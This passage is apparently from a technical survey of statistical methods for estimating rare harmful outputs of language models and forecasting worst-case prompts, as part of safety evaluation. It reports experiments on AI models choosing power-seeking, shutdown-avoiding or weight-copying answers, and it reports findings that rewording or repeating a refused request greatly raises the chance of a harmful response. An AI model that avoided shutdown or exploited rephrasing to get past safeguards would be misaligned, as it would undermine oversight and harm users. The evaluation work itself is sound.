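This could explain why most of SABER's forecasts were too low, although 12 overlapping combinations are weak evidence. Biroli's forecasts from 100 variations of each prompt remained accurate up to 10,000 variations, but the tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly an attack that adds noise inside the model. The paper does not establish which distribution suits a leading commercial model. A tester can at least check a forecast against data already collected, for example by using the first ten attempts at each request to predict the result after 100.

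Both approaches assume that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, as when a script generates random variations. They therefore don't describe an attacker who learns from each reply.

### What 10,000 samples revealed

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a harmful request affects the chance of getting at least one harmful response. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five open models without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once deterministically and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one response that the grader classified as harmful.

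| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each gives one answer per request, but after 10,000 samples per request, Llama has produced harmful responses to more of the requests. Qwen had produced harmful responses to more requests until about 1,000 samples per request. The single answers were generated without random sampling, so part of each model's increase may come from the higher temperature used for repeated sampling rather than from the number of attempts.

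Grading errors could explain another part. With 10,000 responses per request, a grader that wrongly flags just one acceptable response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging a perfectly safe request at least once:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

This is almost all of Qwen's 63.9%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model graders make mistakes but don't report a false-positive rate for their own grader, a small model fine-tuned for the task.

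Olmo's result limits how many of the flagged failures could be false positives. If the grader's false positive rate was the same for all five models and all requests, it could not be much above 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests even if Olmo never failed. At that rate, at least 68% of the requests must have produced a real failure in Llama-3.1-8B, but for Phi-4 the figure could be as low as 11%. The main finding for Llama is therefore probably sound. The argument is weaker if the grader makes more mistakes on some models' responses than on others', as Fiedler found with other graders.

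People could settle much of this by reviewing the flagged responses to each request until they confirm one failure.

False positives affect forecasts as well as counts. They give every request a small chance of appearing to succeed on each attempt, so even a request that never truly succeeds will eventually seem to. To wrongly flag fewer than 5% of safe requests over 10,000 attempts each, a grader needs a false-positive rate below about 5 in a million. Ten times as many attempts would require a rate ten times lower.

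### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

Attackers who repeat a request are only part of the problem, because a released model also receives prompts that nobody tested. In this case, the prompts that matter are those with the highest failure probabilities. The method of Jones and colleagues uses the most failure-prone prompts in a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set:

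1. Draw $m$ test prompts from the population of interest and estimate the per-query failure probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the fraction of test prompts that scored at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score.
5. Extend the line to the fraction $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected after release. Convert the score at that point back to a probability, $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

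The result is the forecast *worst-query risk*, the highest failure probability among the $n$ prompts. A developer can also use the line in reverse to forecast the fraction of prompts with a failure probability above 50%. To forecast the chance of at least one failure, the researchers combined measured probabilities for ordinary prompts with forecast probabilities for extreme ones.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three known shapes. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction above a score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues assume this shape and argue for it partly by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls as training grows, so the main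 support is how well their forecasts perform.

As a simplified example, suppose the highest failure probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is one in 10,000, and the top 1% of prompts all have probabilities of at least one in a million. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Highest failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
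| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The tester would almost certainly have seen no failures in one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts. The probabilities make the forecast possible because they show that some prompts are more likely than others to produce a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues covered 19 kinds of dangerous information, ten about chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each kind, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts intended to draw out the information. The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and versions of both without chat training. To save computation, they usually measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities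 without sampling.

Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the test prompts. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally fails badly. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 later ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

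The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. They tended to overestimate the risk of failure, which is better for a safety decision than underestimating it.

A single sentence poorly represents the many ways of giving dangerous information, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword anywhere in the response. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The main text gives the error in probability as 0.172, but the appendix gives 0.12. When the worst prompt in the test had a failure probability below 50% but the worst later prompt was above 50%, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time.

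Researchers tested whether system prompts could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose undesirable actions in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying its weights or other important information elsewhere. Across 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medicine, forecasts of the worst-query risk (the highest probability of the bad answer under any one prompt) were off by an average of 0.05. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases where forecasts are more useful, when no system prompt in the test had given the bad answer a probability above 50%. A model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would do when it can act freely.

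Testers could also use the forecasts to plan a search. In 223 comparisons, the researchers predicted whether a cheap model writing many attack prompts or an expensive one writing fewer would find the prompt more likely to cause a failure. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two prompts' true probabilities of causing a failure differed by a factor of more than 100.

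None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion prompts from users would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but small errors in the line would cause very large errors in the prediction. In the simplified example, the line predicts that one prompt in 2.4 billion has a failure probability above 50%. If the top 1% of prompts had started at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the prediction would have been about one in 400 trillion. Fitting ten points makes the line steadier than fitting two, but the line still depends on a handful of prompts.

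### Rewording and unseen prompts

The wording of a request can affect the probability of failure more than its content does. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated the failure probabilities by weighted sampling, which needs far fewer responses than direct sampling. One request about spreading prejudice had a 0.02% probability of failure on Qwen2.5-7B, but its worst paraphrase had a 45% probability.

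For 100 of the requests, the researchers checked the worst paraphrase directly by sampling 100 responses to it and 100 to the original. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4. A forecast of failures over repeated attempts at the original wording would therefore greatly underestimate the risk from users who rephrase a refused request.

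To predict the risk from new wordings, they split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for the test and 70% standing in for prompts after release. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of test prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is then

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a failure probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts also has a failure probability above 10%. The forecasts followed the actual results closely on a graph, but the paper gives no average error.

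This was an easier test than forecasting for new users. Because the split was random, nearly every request in the larger group also had paraphrases in the test group, so the larger group mostly contained new wordings of requests already tested. The method uses only the probabilities observed in the test, without fitting a line through the highest ones, so if no test prompt has a failure probability above 50%, it predicts that no prompt will, however many users send.

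### When extrapolation fails

All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Suppose a product gains a new group of users who send one in every 10,000 of its prompts, and each of their prompts has a 10% chance of causing a failure. In a million prompts, this group would cause about ten failures. Even a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from the new mix would have only about a 10% chance of including a prompt from the group. Jones and colleagues did not test their method on a changed population.

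New attacks cause the same problem more suddenly. SABER's $a$ and $b$ describe one attack on one set of requests with one model and grader, so they can't predict how often a jailbreak published next month will succeed. Changing the model also makes the old fit unreliable, so the developer has to redo the forecast with new prompts, as when testing any repair.

The tail is hardest to estimate when testing has found no failures. The method of Jones and colleagues needs at least ten prompts with measurable failure probabilities. If every prompt has a failure probability below one in a million, 100 responses to each will almost certainly contain no failures, leaving no line to fit. Token probabilities can give a non-zero probability for one exact sentence, but not for every possible harmful answer.

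Some failures may also have no milder versions to measure. In the earlier example of a model that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, every other prompt has a failure probability of zero, so measuring those prompts doesn't help predict the failure.

Developers can catch some of these problems by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among the prompts that a deployed model receives and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. If that probability rises much faster than predicted, the developer knows the original forecast no longer applies, possibly before anyone has seen a harmful response.

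## Estimating very small failure probabilities by weighted sampling

Forecasts of the worst prompt start from per-query failure probabilities. When these probabilities are small, measuring them by direct sampling takes a very long time. *Importance sampling* can measure them with far fewer responses. The tester draws responses from a second system that fails often, then weights each failure to correct for the difference between the two systems.

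### How the weights work

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the real model gives response $y$ to a fixed prompt, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the second system, the *sampler*, gives it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. The per-query failure probability is

$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The second sum is an average over responses drawn from the sampler, in which each failure has the weight $w(y)=P(y)/Q(y)$. With $n$ responses from the sampler, the estimate is

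$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(y_i)\,h(y_i)$$

A failure that the sampler produces 1,000 times as often as the real model does counts as a thousandth of a failure. The tester can calculate the failure's probability under both the sampler and the real model by multiplying token probabilities, as in the extraction tests. If the sampler can produce every failure that the real model can, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true probability.

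Suppose the true failure probability is 0.0001 and the tester can draw 1,000 samples. The table compares direct sampling with a sampler that produces failures 10% of the time and gives every failure the same weight. The relative standard error is the typical size of the random error as a share of the true value.

| | Direct sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample is a failure | 0.01% | 10% |
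| Expected failures in 1,000 samples | 0.1 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.001 |
| Relative standard error | 316% | 9.5% |

If a share $s$ of the $n$ samples are failures, and those failures all have equal weight, the relative standard error of the estimated failure probability is $\sqrt{(1-s)/(ns)}$. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million responses to reach a relative standard error of 9.5%.

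Unequal weights reduce the advantage. If the standard deviation of the failures' weights is three times their mean, the relative standard error rises from 9.5% to 31%. The ideal sampler would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model produces them. Every weight would then equal $p$, and one sample would give $p$ exactly, but building this sampler would require already knowing $p$.

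### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the painkiller assistant makes two kinds of dangerous mistake when answering one question. It overstates the daily maximum with probability 0.00002. With probability 0.00008, it gives the right maximum but tells the user to take the tablets too close together. The sampler produces the first mistake in 10% of responses and the second in only one in a million.

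A test of 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of missing the second mistake. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent relative error of only 9.5%. In the one test in 1,000 that catches the second mistake, that response has a weight of 80 and the estimate rises to 0.08, 800 times the true rate. Over many tests the estimates average to the true rate, but no single test gives an estimate close to it.

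Testers can check whether a few failures dominate the estimate by calculating the *effective sample size* of the failures' weights:

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for 100 failures with equal weights is 100. If one failure has half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is about four, and the estimate is nearly worthless. As a second check, the weights of all samples, including safe ones, should average about 1. A much lower average means the sampler rarely produces some of the real model's usual responses.

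The painkiller test would normally pass both checks, because they use only the responses that the sampler produced. Finding the missing failures takes a large direct sample. If the estimate of 0.00002 were right, 100,000 responses from the real assistant would contain two failures on average, but the true rate produces ten. The excess would be statistically significant about 93% of the time. The tester can also calculate how likely the sampler was to produce each failure found this way, which shows what kinds of failure the sampler misses. Because this check needs so many responses, it makes sense to run it on a few prompts and use importance sampling for the rest.

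Another precaution is to draw half the samples from the real model and calculate the weights for the mixture, so that no weight can exceed 2. In the painkiller example, about 4% of tests would catch the second mistake, and their estimates would be about 20 times too high instead of 800 times. The other 96% of tests would still give estimates that are too low.

### Results for five open models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five models and 313 harmful requests for which they had drawn 10,000 direct responses each. For each request, they drew 1,000 responses from a version of the model altered to fail more often. Most of the weighted estimates were close to the direct ones, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy.

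They also tested two of the models on harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (inventing facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped most with sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviors.

The comparison on harmful requests leaves out every request with no failures in 10,000 direct responses, which is about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B. It therefore gives little evidence about the rarest failures, where direct sampling is least practical. One of the paper's estimates, for Phi-4, is five in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling. Even one failure in 10,000 direct responses gives only an imprecise rate to compare against, because its 95% interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.06%.

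In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the same estimator against their own method and got much worse results. They used 1,024 samples per run on Llama-3.1-8B and averaged five runs.

| Subject of the request | Failure rate in 10,000 direct samples | Failure rate of the altered model | Error of the weighted estimate |
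|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.3% | 31% too low |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 1.9% | 44% too low |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% too high |

The third column suggests a problem with the setup. Importance sampling helps only if the sampler fails much more often than the real model, and here the sampler failed less often on two of the three subjects. The results are therefore weak evidence against the estimator, but they show that a tester should check the sampler's failure rate before trusting its estimates.

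Liu and colleagues' other experiment is a better test of the missing-failure problem. They used a small model trained on children's stories and counted a story as a failure if its automated toxicity score exceeded a threshold. After drawing the weighted samples, they lowered the threshold in three steps and reused the samples to estimate the higher failure rates. With the original threshold, the estimator of Angell and colleagues was off by only 3%. With the lower thresholds, its estimates were 20%, 36% and 58% too low. The sampler had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted, so a tester who widens the definition of failure needs to draw new samples.

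Grading errors can distort the estimate far more than in direct sampling. In the example with a true rate of 0.0001, each safe response from the sampler has a weight of about 1.1, more than 1,000 times the weight of a real failure. If the grader wrongly flags one of the 900 safe responses, the estimate will be about 12 times the true rate. Such an error stands out because of its large weight, so a person can review the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

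Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single requests to models that don't reason before they answer. They describe how to extend it to conversations with a simulated user. But the weights from successive turns multiply, so small mismatches between the sampler and the real model could make the weights very uneven in a long conversation.

### Failures caused by rare inputs

If only rare prompts cause failures, measuring the failure rate takes a different method. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of measuring such a rate *low-probability estimation*. The model always outputs its most likely next token, and the randomness comes from the input. For an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a target token $t$, the tester wants

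$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[M(x)=t]$$

Importance sampling also works here, with weights based on the probabilities of inputs instead of responses. One version calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the model's score for the target. It makes the tokens that raise the score more common, draws inputs from the new distribution, weights them, and repeats the process to improve the distribution. The other version takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

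Both versions estimate a probability of zero unless they find at least one input that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal state just before it chooses a token. Their main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the state for $n$ random inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial states, and calculates the share that would produce the target. This can give a nonzero estimate even if none of the $n$ inputs triggered the target, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

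The researchers tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions, such as random English words. For each combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens whose probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, and both approaches beat direct sampling.

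That ranking depends on how the researchers scored the estimates. Ordinary squared error would mostly reflect the largest probabilities, so Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability $q$ to the estimate $\hat q$:

$$\frac{q}{\hat q}-\ln\frac{q}{\hat q}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester with a real model would not know those probabilities.

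Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

$$\int_{q}^{\hat q}(u-q)(u+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,du$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With $\alpha=1.5$, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low have about the same loss, and a larger $\alpha$ penalises underestimates more. Before averaging over many targets, each loss is rescaled so that the same relative error counts about equally at one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The loss is *proper*, so a tester who is unsure of the true value minimises the expected loss by reporting an honest average rather than a deliberately high or low figure.

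### Reaching a rare event in stages

Physicists and engineers have long estimated rare events by breaking them into less rare steps. If a score $s$ measures how close a sample is to failure, and $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ are levels of that score ending in failure, then

$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

A probability of one in a billion becomes nine steps with a probability of one in ten each. *Multilevel splitting* estimates the steps in turn:

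1. Draw 1,000 samples and score them.
2. Set the first level so that 10% of the samples reach it. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the samples are failures, then multiply the shares that reached each level.

In the ideal case, nine rounds of 1,000 samples estimate a probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples for the same precision. The real error is larger if the copies remain too similar to one another.

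Parulekar and Liu applied this method to a model's internal states, using the target token's lead over its closest rival as the score. They tested it on the models and targets that Wu and Hilton had used. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. The two importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets.

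A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer QLD's overestimates. But neither method offers a guarantee, because splitting draws internal states from a fitted distribution, and some of these may not correspond to any real input. The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%.

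The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues applies a similar idea to responses while the model is still writing them. Suppose the model has started 100 responses, each with a weight of 1%, and four look likely to fail. The method separates these four from the other 96, then copies or discards responses at random until each group has 50, keeping each group's total weight the same. Responses in the group likely to fail now have a weight of 0.08% each, and the others 1.92%. The model continues all 100 responses, and the method regroups them at regular intervals. If the only responses that fail are five with a final weight of 0.08% each, the estimated failure probability is $5\times0.08\%$, or 0.4%.

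The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it inefficient. On one story prompt with a failure probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best of the configurations that Liu and colleagues highlight needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. It grouped responses by the model's internal state at first and by toxicity score later. Grouping by toxicity score alone took 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, and the estimator of Angell and colleagues took about 1.6 times as many by the same formula. Halving the number of samples is a modest saving, but the samples remain usable when the definition of failure changes, because every word comes from the real model. In the experiment with lower toxicity thresholds, estimates from the configurations that used internal states stayed within 3% of the direct estimates.

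Dorman and colleagues took another method from statistical physics. They aim to draw responses from a *tilted* distribution, which favours extreme values of a score $\phi$:

$$P_\lambda(y)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}P(y)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly the distribution favours high or low scores, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To sample from this tilted distribution, they cut the current response at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours the desired scores. They repeat this many times while gradually strengthening the tilt. They then combine the samples from all the tilts, use them to estimate the unknown values of $Z(\lambda)$, and weight the samples to recover the original distribution.

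Their test used another small model of children's stories and treated hard-to-read text as the unwanted behaviour. The method generated about eight million responses, but because it often reused the beginning of an earlier response, this took roughly as many tokens as generating 4.2 million directly. It estimated the probabilities of readability scores that were orders of magnitude too rare for the direct sample to detect. The researchers discarded the start of each run and any tilt for which separate runs disagreed, then resampled whole runs to get confidence intervals. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some estimates of the smallest probabilities by almost their full value, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

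The method needs a score that changes gradually. If a grader only labels responses "safe" or "harmful", almost every response gets the same score, so the tilt can't favour those closer to harm. A tester would need a substitute score that rises as a response gets closer to harm. An extreme score may also pick out something other than the intended failure. For example, many of the hardest-to-read stories repeated the same syllable dozens of times instead of using sophisticated prose.

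### Lower bounds without sampling error

A tester who finds a harmful response can calculate its exact probability from the token probabilities. A model gives only one response at a time, so the probabilities of different responses add up. If $F$ is the set of all harmful responses and $S$ is the set that the tester has found,

$$\sum_{y\in S}P(y)\ \le\ \sum_{y\in F}P(y)=p$$

If a model can give two different harmful responses with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, its failure probability is at least 0.0004. Nazeri and colleagues add probabilities in this way to calculate what they call sound lower bounds. A poor search for harmful responses makes the bound smaller, but no search method can push it above the true failure probability.

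A complete response of 100 tokens usually has a tiny probability, about $10^{-30}$ if each token has a probability of 50%. The researchers therefore check responses as the model writes them. Once the beginning of a response is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful, add the beginning's probability to the total, and stop extending the response. This also prevents double counting. The search tries the most probable and most harmful-looking beginnings first, using the model's internal state as a guide.

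The table shows results at a temperature of 1, with a budget of 1,000 tokens and sampling restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. The upper limits come from the Clopper-Pearson method applied to direct samples with the same budget.

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Sound lower bound | 95% upper limit from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosives | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ | 26% |
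| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosives | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hacking Wi-Fi | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | 10% |

Direct sampling found no failures, so its lower limits were all zero. The new bounds prove that failures are possible, but they allow a very wide range of failure probabilities. For Phi-4, the lower and upper limits are 13 orders of magnitude apart, partly because the small budget allowed only about 12 direct responses from the model.

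A sound lower bound can prove that a system fails too often. At a temperature of 0.4, the researchers obtained a lower bound of 1.3 failures per million responses to the bank robbery prompt. If a developer allowed at most one failure per million, this bound would prove that the model exceeded the limit. A bound of $10^{-14}$ would not prove that the model met the limit, because the search may have missed nearly all the harmful responses.

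The proof also depends on the grader and the sampling settings. In the first three experiments, the grader flagged any response containing a word from a short list, even one that used the word only in a warning. A bound calculated for sampling from the ten most likely tokens doesn't apply to a product that samples from all of them.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the access they need and in what they can establish. The guarantees in the table all assume correct grading.

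| Method | Access needed | Question answered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs | How often does a prompt, or a population of prompts, cause failures? | Upper bound at a stated confidence |
| Importance sampling of responses (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | How often does one prompt cause failures? | Unbiased if the sampler can produce every failure |
| Importance sampling of inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Model weights and the exact input distribution | How often do random inputs cause a given output? | Unbiased in principle, but often zero in practice |
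| QLD, or splitting on internal states (Parulekar and Liu) | Model weights and sample inputs | How often do random inputs cause a given output? | None |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Partial responses, and internal states for the best results | How often does one prompt cause failures? | Unbiased however the tester groups responses |
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs, and the ability to continue a partial response | How often does a score reach extreme values? | Approaches the true value as the runs get longer |
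| Sound lower bounds (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities, and internal states to guide the search | How often does one prompt cause failures, at the very least? | Never above the true value |

Most of these methods are available only to the developer or to testers with the model's weights, so outsiders usually have to rely on direct sampling.

Direct sampling is also the only method in the table that gives an upper bound at a stated confidence, so even the developer needs millions of direct responses to show that a prompt causes failures less than once in a million. Weighted sampling can help the developer decide which prompts to test by direct sampling. If it estimates a failure probability of one in 10,000 for one prompt and one in a billion for another, the first needs attention now, and a few tens of thousands of direct responses will probably confirm the estimate.
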